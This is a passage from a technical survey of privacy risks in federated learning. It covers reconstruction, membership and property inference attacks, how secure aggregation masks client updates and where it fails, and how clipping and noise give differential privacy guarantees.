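| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Passive | 1 | 128 | Photographs | Untrained, fully connected first layer | About 95% of records, exactly |
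| Kalikman and colleagues | Passive | 1 | 8 short texts | Wikipedia text | Gemma 3 | Word score of 92; 19 with noise |
| Wang and colleagues | Passive | 1 or more | Up to 8 | Small photographs | Untrained ResNets in training mode | Almost nothing |
| Fan and colleagues | Passive | 1 | 64 | Skin lesions | Pretrained ResNet10 | PSNR of 22.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Passive | 12 | 16 | Tissue slides | Pretrained ResNet10 | PSNR of 13.6; 20% recognizable |
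| Gong and colleagues | Altering | 1 | 256 | Photographs | Small convolutional network | PSNR of 41.6 |
| Diana and colleagues | Altering | Several | 1,024 records in total | Census records | Network with a layer set by the attacker | At least 25%, exactly |

All of these attackers see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The passive attacks all involve far fewer local steps than the 300 that a client took per round in one of McMahan and colleagues' first experiments. Updates from that many steps may be much safer, but small clients do not produce them. The Brazilian hospital with 86 patients would take only three steps to pass once over its data in batches of 32, so the clients with the fewest patients would get the least protection from local training.

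## Detecting who was in the data and inferring traits of a group

An attacker who can't reconstruct any record may still find out whose records a client holds, or what those people have in common. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In property inference, the attacker wants to learn a trait of a client's dataset that the model wasn't trained to predict, such as whether the people in its photographs wear glasses.

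### A fact about smokers and a fact about one smoker

Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a smoker who never took part in the study. Like the bank in the EDPB's example, the insurer has applied a fact about a population to one person. This is a standard example in privacy theory because the only way to prevent the inference is to prevent the study from finding the link between smoking and cancer.

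Membership inference excludes such facts by comparing two cases, much as the EDPB's test does. In one, a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients, including Ana. In the other, it trains the same kind of model without Ana. The attacker has Ana's record, sees one of the models and has to decide whether she was in its training data. Knowing that smoking causes cancer doesn't help, because both models reflect it. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, similarly define privacy leakage as what a model reveals about its training records beyond what models trained on other data from the same population would reveal.

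The distinction between learning about a population and learning about an individual can disappear when the population is one person. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues discuss attacks that generate a typical example of one of a classifier's categories. From a model that sorts faces by gender, such an attack produced a generic woman's face, which did not reveal whether any particular woman was in the training data. But if a model recognizes individuals, each category holds one person's photographs, so the typical example is a picture of that person.

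Two rates describe how well a membership attack works. The true positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members. Suppose an attack identifies 12% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If half the people tested are members, over 99% of the people flagged are members. If the attacker tests a whole city in which one person in 1,000 is a member, only about 11% of the people flagged are members. The AUC summarizes the trade-off between the two rates. It is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

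The harm from revealing that someone was in the training data depends on the dataset. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis, whereas membership in a dataset drawn from the general population may reveal almost nothing. Detecting membership can also help patients, who could use it as evidence that a company trained on medical records without permission.

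### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model is usually more confident about them than about similar records it was not trained on. The simplest attack labels every record on which the model is very confident as training data. This produces many false positives because some records are easy for any model to predict.

Better attacks compare the model's confidence on a record with that of reference models the attacker has trained, some with the record and some without, to see which group the model resembles. Shokri and colleagues introduced an early version in 2017, and Yeom and colleagues then linked the attacker's advantage to the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). That gap doesn't fully predict how well an attack works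 when the attacker can see the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues attacked two image networks with gaps of 16 and 18 percentage points. Their attack was right 64% of the time on the network with 1.7 million parameters and 74% of the time on the one with 25.6 million, compared with 50% for guessing.

A plain average shows why unusual records are the easiest to detect. Suppose a hospital publishes the average of $n$ patients' readings, and the attacker knows the mean and standard deviation in the population. Including a patient whose reading is $m$ standard deviations from the mean shifts the average by $m/n$ standard deviations. By chance alone, the average varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The AUC is therefore roughly

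$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. With 100 patients, the AUC is 0.53 for someone one standard deviation from the mean and 0.76 for someone ten away.

When each patient has many measurements, almost every patient's record is far from the mean. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that for averages of bell-curve data with any number of measurements, the only property of a record that affects the best attack's success is its overall distance from the mean. A typical record with $d$ independent measurements is about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations away. If each of the 100 patients has 10,000 measurements, that distance is about 100, and the AUC is practically 1 even for ordinary patients. Genetic data can have this form, and Homer and colleagues used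 it in 2008 for one of the first membership attacks.

### What an observer of every round gains

Now suppose the hospital adds 100 patients at a time and publishes a new running average after each batch. After 100 batches, the average covers 10,000 patients. For the patient ten standard deviations from the mean, an attacker who sees only this final average gets an AUC of 0.53. An attacker who saw the averages just before and just after the patient joined can work out that batch's own average by subtraction, and gets an AUC of 0.76 however many batches follow. Michel and colleagues show that this is the best possible attack for someone who knows which batch to check, and they note that an attacker could learn this from a subscription date or the number of a federated round.

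In federated learning, a client often trains on the same records over many rounds, and each round gives the server another chance to detect them. Nasr and colleagues tested this with four participants. Training pushes the gradient on training records towards zero, so their attack computes the target record's gradient on each model the attacker has seen. A second neural network then predicts from these gradients whether the record was in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

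| Attacker | Small photographs | Texas hospital discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant, passive | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| Server, passive | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| Server, active | 87.3 | 71.7 |

The active server changes the model to raise its loss on the target record. If the client holds that record, its next round of training sharply lowers the loss again. The server also withholds the other participants' contributions, so the client's model reflects its own data more strongly.

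These figures probably overstate the risk in most federations, because the attacker already knew half of the members and used them to train the attack. Having more participants also reduces the risk. In a test with another network, a passive participant's attack accuracy fell from 89% with two participants to 67% with five. On the Texas records, the passive server did slightly worse than an attacker with the parameters of a centrally trained model, because averaging dilutes each client's influence.

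Membership inference gets easier as training goes on. An attack by the server was right 57% of the time when it used five of the first 25 rounds, and 85% of the time when it used five rounds between the 100th and the 300th. Du and colleagues found that reconstruction works best early on, so no stage of training is safe from both attacks. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that attacks that track a model's loss on a record over many rounds do better than attacks that examine the updates alone. An attacker may also work out when a record entered the data, a problem that *Timing is Everything* (2026) traces to work by Jagielski and colleagues.

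### Near-certain detection behind a reassuring average

Until 2026, researchers considered common medical models largely safe from membership inference, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML (2026)). A *Nature* study by Knolle and colleagues, published in June 2026, challenged this view by measuring the risk to each patient separately. It covered seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The attacker sees only the finished model's prediction for the target record, so training the model with federated learning gives no protection against this attack.

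For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every patient was therefore in the training data of 100 models and missing from that of the other 100. For each record, they compared the confidence of the two groups of models:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

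Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the (transformed) confidence scores from models trained with and without the record. Each patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, since recognizing one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset included a small group of patients who were highly vulnerable, even though the researchers had taken care to avoid overfitting, and the attack succeeded almost perfectly against some of them. An average hides such patients, as it does with reconstruction. If 990 patients have an AUC of 0.5 and ten have an AUC of 1, the average is 0.505. Many researchers now report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate instead, but Knolle and colleagues found that this also understates the danger because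 it is still one figure for the whole dataset. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The European regulators' test of anonymity likewise requires the risk to be insignificant for each person.

The patient scores are for a well-equipped attacker who knows how confident such models are with and without each record. In a more realistic test, Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using only a third public model as a reference, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

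An attacker also needs the target's record, but part of it may be enough. The attack was weaker overall when it used only emergency patients' age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or only one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram, but it still had a high AUC for some patients.

### Which models and patients leak most

Larger models exposed many more people. With a small network trained on the skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more. The proportion rose to one patient in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, one in 1,000 with a vision transformer, and one in ten with a transformer using higher-resolution images. The larger models were also better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues take this as support for a theory that a model must fit rare cases individually to do well on them, and conclude that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable.

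However, much of the leakage may come with no gain in accuracy. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of fixed image models for chest X-rays. After 30 passes over the data, the leakage from one classifier had an AUC of at least 0.9 for 59% of patients. After five passes, this was true for only 3% of patients, and the classifier's diagnoses were just as accurate. With another image model and dataset, stopping early slightly reduced accuracy.

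The patients at greatest risk tended to come from groups with few records. In the emergency department data, Knolle and colleagues found that patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the 1% of records easiest to detect as in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the easiest 1% in their dataset, although the models predicted only breast density and never received the tumour findings. Group size explains part of this pattern, but the correlation was only weak to moderate.

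Askari and Golnari found little evidence that some patients are easier to single out because models pick up their race, sex or age from the image. How strongly an image model encoded these traits had almost no relation to a patient's risk, and removing most of the information about them that a simple linear method could detect did not reduce leakage. Unusual medical findings mattered more, though all the factors they measured left most of the variation unexplained. They also warn that taking each patient's highest score exaggerates the effect of having many images. But when they assigned membership at random, 99% of patients scored below about 0.61, so chance can't explain scores close to 1.

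The type of model also matters. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested three models on emergency department data. Training on a patient's records significantly changed the predictions for 94% of those records with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but for only 4% with a neural network and 0.8% with logistic regression. A few predictions also changed for the same patients' later records, so an attacker might not need the exact record used in training. This can also harm patients directly, because models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition when they returned.

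Hospitals can test for these risks before they release a model. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for biomedical data, each client can run a membership attack on its own records and block the release if the model is too revealing.

### Traits of a whole client

Protecting every individual in a dataset does not hide what the dataset is like as a whole. Suppose a hospital reports what share of its 1,000 patients have diabetes, with a random error of about one percentage point. Adding or removing one patient changes the share by at most about 0.1 points, so the error hides each patient fairly well. But anyone can still tell whether the share is nearer 10% or 30%. Hiding that would require the report to look much the same with or without the entire hospital's data. Melis and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, differential privacy for single records limits membership inference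 but not property inference.

A hospital's diabetes rate may not be a secret, but the records on a phone usually all belong to one person, so a trait of that dataset is a fact about that person. Whoever runs the server may still learn that the phone's owner often writes about depression, even if they can't tell whether a particular message was in the data.

Melis and colleagues ran the founding experiment on property inference in federated learning in 2019. Two participants trained a shared network to recognize gender in photographs, and one of them, the attacker, tried to detect a trait in the other's photographs. The attacker subtracted its own update from the change in the shared model to get the other participant's gradient for each batch. It also had its own photographs, labelled by whether they had the trait. In each round, it computed gradients on batches with and without the trait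 and used them to train a second classifier. It then applied this classifier to the other participant's gradients to infer whether each batch had the trait.

The attack identified batches of people wearing sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0, and did equally well for batches of Black people. Neither trait had more than a negligible correlation with gender in the data. The network's early layers separated the photographs by race, although the task didn't require it. These tests were easy because everyone in each batch had the trait. In a harder test, the attacker looked for a particular person who appeared in half of a batch's photographs, and the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the people tested. The attacker could also detect when someone's photographs entered the training data and when they left it.

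Text revealed traits even more directly. When the participants trained a model to predict the scores in reviews of health services, the attacker could tell almost perfectly what kind of doctor a batch of reviews was about. The gradient showed which words occurred in the batch, and words such as "pregnancy" or "psychiatrist" indicated the doctor's specialty.

The attack needs suitable examples, which are easy to find for sunglasses but harder for a particular person. Its success also depends on the number of participants. With one gradient per batch, the AUC for photographs was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but fell with more, while some review authors could still be recognized among 30 participants. With FedAvg and three or five participants, the attack detected two people whose photographs made up 80% of one client's data, but it failed for two others. Sharing just 10% of the gradient's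 entries helped only a little, lowering the AUC for inferring which region a text's author came from from 0.93 to 0.84.

With more than two participants, the attacker in these experiments saw only the others' combined update. It could learn that someone's data had a trait, but not whose, unless other information identified the participant. In one test, a third participant who had photographs of a particular person joined after 250 rounds, and the attacker's score for that person rose sharply almost immediately.

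## What adding updates together hides

Most attacks that reconstruct records start from a single client's update. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, because FedSGD and FedAvg use only their weighted sum. Secure aggregation lets the server compute that sum without learning the individual updates.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9, and the server must compute their total. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number in that range, called a mask. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 55, and B and C on 12. Within each pair, one client adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

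| Client | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 30 + 55 = 89 | 89 |
| B | 7 − 30 + 12 = −11 | 89 |
| C | 9 − 55 − 12 = −58 | 42 |

The server adds 89, 89 and 42 to get 220, which is 20 modulo 100. For each mask, one client added it and another subtracted it, so only the true total is left.

The messages reveal nothing else. A and B hold different numbers but sent the same message. If the clients had held 10, 10 and 0 instead, masks of 30, 49 and 9 would have produced the same messages. For any three inputs that total 20, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of masks lead to these messages, so the messages give the server no evidence for one set of inputs over another.

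An update is a long list of such numbers, and each entry gets its own masks. Clients first have to round the entries to integers. According to *DisAgg* (2026), rounding has a negligible effect on the model if the range of integers is large enough, for instance at least $2^{32}$ values instead of 100.

### Dropouts, collusion and invented clients

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a protocol for phones. Each pair of phones agrees on a short secret seed, and both phones expand it into the same long mask, because exchanging full-length masks would use far too much data. With 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit numbers in each update, the protocol transfers 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected.

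Phones also drop out partway through. Suppose C loses its connection before sending its masked update. The server has 89 + 89, which is 78 modulo 100, but this total still includes the masks that C's update would have canceled. Those masks add up to 67, and 78 − 67 gives 11, the correct total for A and B. To let the server find the 67, each client starts by splitting the secret key used to generate its masks into shares and giving one to each of the other clients. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it.

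This repair can expose C's number if C was only slow. C's message of 42 may arrive after the server has learned the 67, and 42 + 67 is 9 modulo 100, which is C's number. A dishonest server could also get it by pretending that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add another mask that it shares with nobody, and split that mask into shares too. If C's private mask is 20, it sends 62 instead of 42. The server can ask the other clients for the key behind C's pairwise masks if C has dropped out, or for C's private mask if C has survived, and an honest client never reveals both. A server that adds 67 to C's late message gets 29, and can't tell how much of that is C's number.

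The server relays all messages between clients, so it could still tell some of them that C had dropped out and others that C had survived. In the version of the protocol designed for dishonest servers, clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures before they reveal any shares. They also need a trusted registry of identities. Without one, a server could invent 999 clients, choose their updates and subtract them from the total to get the update of the only real client. A registry helps less if the server's operator can register 999 real devices of its own.

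Google uses secure aggregation in production. Daly and colleagues report that Google has trained language models for its keyboard with a later, more efficient protocol, which handles thousands of clients per round and models with millions of parameters. However, Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that secure aggregation has seen limited use because devices must stay online through several rounds of messages. In May 2026 they introduced a protocol in which each device submits its data in one message. Small committees of clients then help the server decrypt only the total.

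### The sum and nothing more

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that, when parties are honest but curious, the server and fewer than $t$ clients can pool everything they have seen and still learn nothing about the remaining clients' inputs except their sum. They don't learn even the sum if too few clients finish the protocol.

Collusion still makes the sum more revealing. If C tells the server that its number is 9, the server can subtract that from 20 to get the total for A and B. If B also shares its number, the server can work out A's. No protocol that gives the server the correct sum can prevent this.

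The theorem also doesn't prove that the sum is harmless. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a model whose updates reveal which words a user has typed. With secure aggregation, the server learns that someone in the cohort (the clients whose updates it adds together) typed a certain word, but not who. This is good protection for someone who typed "pregnant", but the word itself could identify someone who typed their own unusual surname.

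Adding updates together can hide which participant holds a record without hiding that one of them does. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which a participant could still discover that one of the companies had trained on a particular sample. The participant could not tell which company, as long as all of them took part in every round. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) also warns that secure aggregation doesn't limit what a published medical result reveals about a donor.

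If only one client takes part, the sum is that client's update and the protocol hides nothing. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol stops if fewer than $t$ clients remain, so a sensible choice of $t$ prevents this. Schemes that add up pieces of updates within smaller groups also need to guard against this. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) warns that if all but one client in such a group drop out, the server sees the remaining client's pieces.

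Adding updates together can also expose a single client's update, even in a large cohort. If 99 of 100 updates are all zeros, the sum is the remaining client's update. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attacks in which a malicious server suppresses every update except its target's. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can learn about one client's data however many clients take part, so a higher minimum cohort size is no defense. The paper's attacks work just as well against a perfect aggregation protocol, because they don't break the protocol.

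### Several sums from the same clients

Suppose the server runs the protocol with A, B and C and gets 20, then runs it again with only A and B and gets 11. C's number must be 9. Each run reveals only a sum, as promised, but the two sums together reveal an individual value, as the two average salaries did.

A rule against cohorts that differ by one client wouldn't be enough. If the server gets 11 for A and B, 16 for B and C, and 13 for A and C, then A's number is

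$$\frac{11 + 13 - 16}{2} = 4$$

and the other two follow. These calculations are exact only if the clients submit the same numbers each time. Hospitals would do so if they used secure aggregation to add up their tables for a linear regression and the data hadn't changed between runs.

When clients train a neural network, their updates change from round to round, so subtracting one sum from another leaves a mixture of changes. But a server that knows who took part in each round can look for patterns over many rounds. If the sums tend to shift in one direction when a particular client takes part, that direction reflects the client's data. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that the attacker doesn't need to recover the client's whole update, and that membership inference was more accurate when the attacker separated out only the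 features its detector used.

Networks without a server produce many overlapping sums in a single round, because each client adds up the models of its own neighbours. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) showed that clients can recover other clients' original updates from these sums and use them to reconstruct training data. The attackers follow the protocol but share what they see with one another. The attack requires exact sums and a sparse network, in which clients have few neighbours and the attackers therefore see different combinations of the same updates. Yu and colleagues tested it on images, tables and text. They also quote an earlier criticism of the common but mistaken assumption that a protocol secure for one sum stays secure over many rounds of training.

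### A client that recovers other clients' sentences

An attacker may need only one sum and no access to the server. In November 2026, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* described an attack by an ordinary participant on the other clients training a shared language model. Like the attacker in Melis and colleagues' experiments, this participant gets the others' average gradient from the change in the shared model. Secure aggregation does not stop this, because the attacker uses only the combined result that every client needs for training.

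The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly, from sums covering up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. It uses a wider part of the network, where the number of different tokens matters rather than how often each occurs, and so gets past the limit that stops *DAGER*.

The attack first works out which tokens the clients used and assembles them into plausible sentences. To check each candidate, it computes the gradient that the sentence would produce on the shared model. If a client trained on the sentence, the average gradient contains a fraction of this gradient, and the fraction should be the same for every token in the sentence. A wrong sentence will usually need a different fraction for each token.

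The check works best for sentences with several tokens that appear in no other sentence, because the gradient entries for those tokens come from only that sentence. Entries for common words such as "the" mix contributions from many sentences. As in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, the attacker subtracts the contribution of each confirmed sentence, which makes some of the remaining sentences clear enough to confirm.

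In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 pieces of film reviews, up to 16 tokens long. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 pieces, and seven more passes recovered another 49. Every sentence the attacker accepted was correct. The attacker's check was less reliable on longer pieces of email, and at 96 tokens a third of the accepted sentences were wrong.

Recovery also fell towards zero as the sums grew, and adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack completely at every noise level tested. The attack works best on models with a particular design, such as Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, 38 of them correct, and none when the sum covered 512 sentences. The paper reports that three earlier attacks, including *DAGER*, recovered no sentences exactly, even from small sums, but this exaggerates the difference between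 the attacks. *DAGER* cannot recover a sentence's last token when a model trains to predict the next token, so it scores zero even if it gets every other token right.

It is less clear how well the attack would work against real FedAvg. The paper uses that name for its training scheme, but in its threat model each client computes one raw gradient on the current model, which makes the scheme FedSGD. The main text reports that recovery stayed the same across 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of local steps, but doesn't say how many steps the clients took. The appendix compares several ways of combining updates, all with one local step. If the steps are few and small, the client's model barely changes and its update is nearly a sum of gradients on the model the attacker knows, so the attack could well succeed. After hundreds of larger steps, the update would no longer closely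 match those gradients. Added noise defeats the attack by making the same match less close, so long local training would probably weaken the attack too.

### Measuring how much a sum hides

From the server's point of view, the other clients' updates act as noise that hides the one it is interested in. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, used this idea to bound the mutual information between one client's update and the sum. For FedSGD with $N$ clients and batches of $B$ records, one round reveals at most

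$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. The logarithm gives the exact answer if the updates follow a bell curve, and the other term allows for how far they depart from one. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the number of clients about halves the bound. Over many rounds, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

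The guarantee can still allow sensitive information to leak. With 100 clients and gradients that vary in 1,000 directions, the logarithmic term alone allows about 7 bits of leakage per round, and revealing a yes-or-no diagnosis takes only one bit. Ngo and colleagues also object that nobody can compute the full bound because its constant is unknown.

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments, and it fell as more clients joined, even when the clients had different kinds of data. With more than 20 clients and FedSGD, one round revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of 32 small colour photographs, which could be as much as the information in 1.6 photographs. With FedAvg, the figure was below 0.1% of the information in a client's 1,000 photographs, which could still be as much as one photograph. A small percentage therefore doesn't rule out extracting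 a complete photograph, though these comparisons don't show that anyone could do so.

Mutual information is also an average over all the data that clients might have, so rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose one person in a million has a disease, and a system reveals to the server exactly who has it. The leakage averages only about 0.00002 bits per person because almost no one has the disease, even though the system exposes everyone who does.

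The theorem also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so their updates vary in the same ways and can hide one another. An unusual client may not have this protection. Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which three clients' updates are zero in entries where a fourth client's update is not. The three updates hide nothing in those entries, so an observer can tell with certainty which of two possible updates the fourth client sent. The researchers consider this very unlikely in practice. It seems more plausible for text, since a gradient can have a separate row for each token and most people never type most rare words.

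Ngo and colleagues measured the worst case instead. They chose two possible updates from one client, as easy to tell apart as possible, and tested whether the server could tell which one was in the sum. With 60 to 90 clients in a single round, the server's chance of mistaking either update for the other could be as low as 0.5%, even for a model with only 210 parameters, and adding clients made little difference.

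The reason is the same one that makes people with many measurements easy to detect in an average. The other clients may hide a difference in any single entry, but the server can combine the evidence from all the entries. If $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two updates, measured in standard deviations of the sum of the others, then for $d$ parameters and $n$ other clients Ngo and colleagues estimate

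$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

Reducing $\Delta$ to 1 would take at least four other clients for every parameter, or about 20 million for McMahan and colleagues' next-word model. Splitting the model into pieces and adding up each piece separately doesn't help, because the server can combine the information from all the pieces.

This test is much easier for the attacker than reconstruction. The server already knows both candidate updates and can simulate what the other clients are likely to send. The formula also allows for more extreme updates than real clients may produce. The result therefore doesn't contradict Elkordy and colleagues' finding that a typical client's update is hard to make out in a large sum. But a client can't count on the other clients' updates to hide an unusual one, since nobody controls how much those updates vary. Clients can control the amount of noise by each adding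 some before the updates are summed.

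## Differential privacy, and whether a model sent without noise can satisfy it

Clients need to know how much noise is enough to protect the data behind their updates. Testing noisy updates against published attacks can't establish this, because a later attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. For example, *TIGER* succeeded on noisy gradients from which *DAGER* had recovered nothing.

Checking each release against earlier ones doesn't work well either. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that such checks can be computationally infeasible and that refusing to answer can itself reveal information. If a hospital withholds a count whenever everyone in the group has the disease, the refusal reveals the diagnosis of everyone in the group.

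Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a release can depend on any one person's data. The limit holds against attacks not yet invented, and against attackers with unlimited computing power and any amount of outside information. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) credits the definition to a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith.

### The definition

Let $M$ be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a release, such as an update or a finished model. Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if they differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$ of possible releases,

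$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its original value, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the change can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

Suppose a patient reports a test result to a researcher but lies with probability 1/4. A patient with a positive result reports "positive" with probability 3/4, and a patient with a negative result does so with probability 1/4. Each answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of patient as from the other, so $e^\varepsilon = 3$, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1, and $\delta$ is zero.

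The allowance $\delta$ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. In the earlier example, a hospital picks one of its 1,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's name and result. Changing one patient's record affects the release only if the hospital picks that patient, so this procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$, even though it exposes a patient every time.

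Anything computed from the release has the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the original data again. A server can average, round or retrain on differentially private updates without weakening their protection.

### One record or one person

A DP guarantee compares only neighbouring datasets, so if neighbours differ in one X-ray, it protects each X-ray separately. Removing a patient with ten X-rays takes ten such changes, and each multiplies the limit on the ratio of output probabilities by $e^\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per X-ray therefore guarantees the patient only an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

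Neighbouring datasets can instead differ in everything one person contributed. For phones, Daly and colleagues describe guarantees that compare models trained with and without one device's data, so they cover all the messages on a phone at once. But someone who types on both a phone and a tablet still counts as two devices.

Definitions also differ on what makes two datasets neighbours. Some require that one can be turned into the other by adding or removing a record, and others by replacing one. Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so when $\delta = 0$, an add-or-remove guarantee of $\varepsilon$ implies a replacement guarantee of $2\varepsilon$.

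### A limit on membership inference

Suppose $D$ includes Ana's record and $D'$ is the same dataset without it. Let $S$ be the set of releases that would lead an attacker to conclude that Ana was in the data. Then $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$ is its false positive rate (FPR), so the definition becomes

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

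*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) defines DP directly in this form. The limit holds even if the attacker already knows Ana's record and everyone else's. It also holds for each person separately, so a good average can't hide a few badly exposed patients, as it did in the overall results for medical models.

With a 1% false positive rate and negligible $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits the true positive rate to about 2.7%. The limit is 7.4% for $\varepsilon = 2$ and 55% for $\varepsilon = 4$. For $\varepsilon = 10$ it is 22,026%, which rules out nothing. Swapping the roles of $D$ and $D'$ gives a second limit,

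$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

but for $\varepsilon = 10$ this still allows 99.996%. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 does restrict attackers who can afford almost no false positives. At a false positive rate of one in a million, they can identify at most 2.2% of members.

### Clipping, adding noise and counting rounds

The usual way to make updates private starts with clipping. If $u$ is an update and $\|u\|$ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the client replaces it with

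$$\text{clip}(u, C) = u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|u\|}\right)$$

With $C = 1$, clipping shrinks the update $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Updates of length $C$ or less stay the same. Du and colleagues found that clipping alone had almost no effect on reconstruction, but it limits how far one contribution can move the sum, and so how much noise is needed to hide it.

What to clip depends on what the guarantee should protect. DP-SGD, the standard method for training private neural networks, clips each record's gradient separately to protect individual records. To protect all the data on a phone together, the phone clips its whole update.

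The next step is to add independent noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the sum. Adding or removing one contribution moves the sum by at most $C$, so the best possible attack has to tell a standard bell curve from one shifted by $\mu = C/\sigma$. Its true positive rate is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. This guarantee is known as Gaussian DP. If the noise is ten times the clipping limit, then $\mu = 0.1$, and at a 1% false positive rate the attack identifies at most 1.3% of members.

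Training takes many rounds, and each one reveals a little more. The simplest way to track the total privacy loss is to add up the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of all the rounds. Bell-curve noise allows a much better rule, in which $\mu$ grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds with the same noise. The table applies this rule to a client that takes part in every round, using values from Kulynych and Honkela.

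| Rounds | Total $\mu$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 400 | 2 | 37% |

One round satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 0.34$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Over 100 rounds, simple addition gives an $\varepsilon$ of 34, while the better rule gives 4.4 with the same $\delta$ as a single round.

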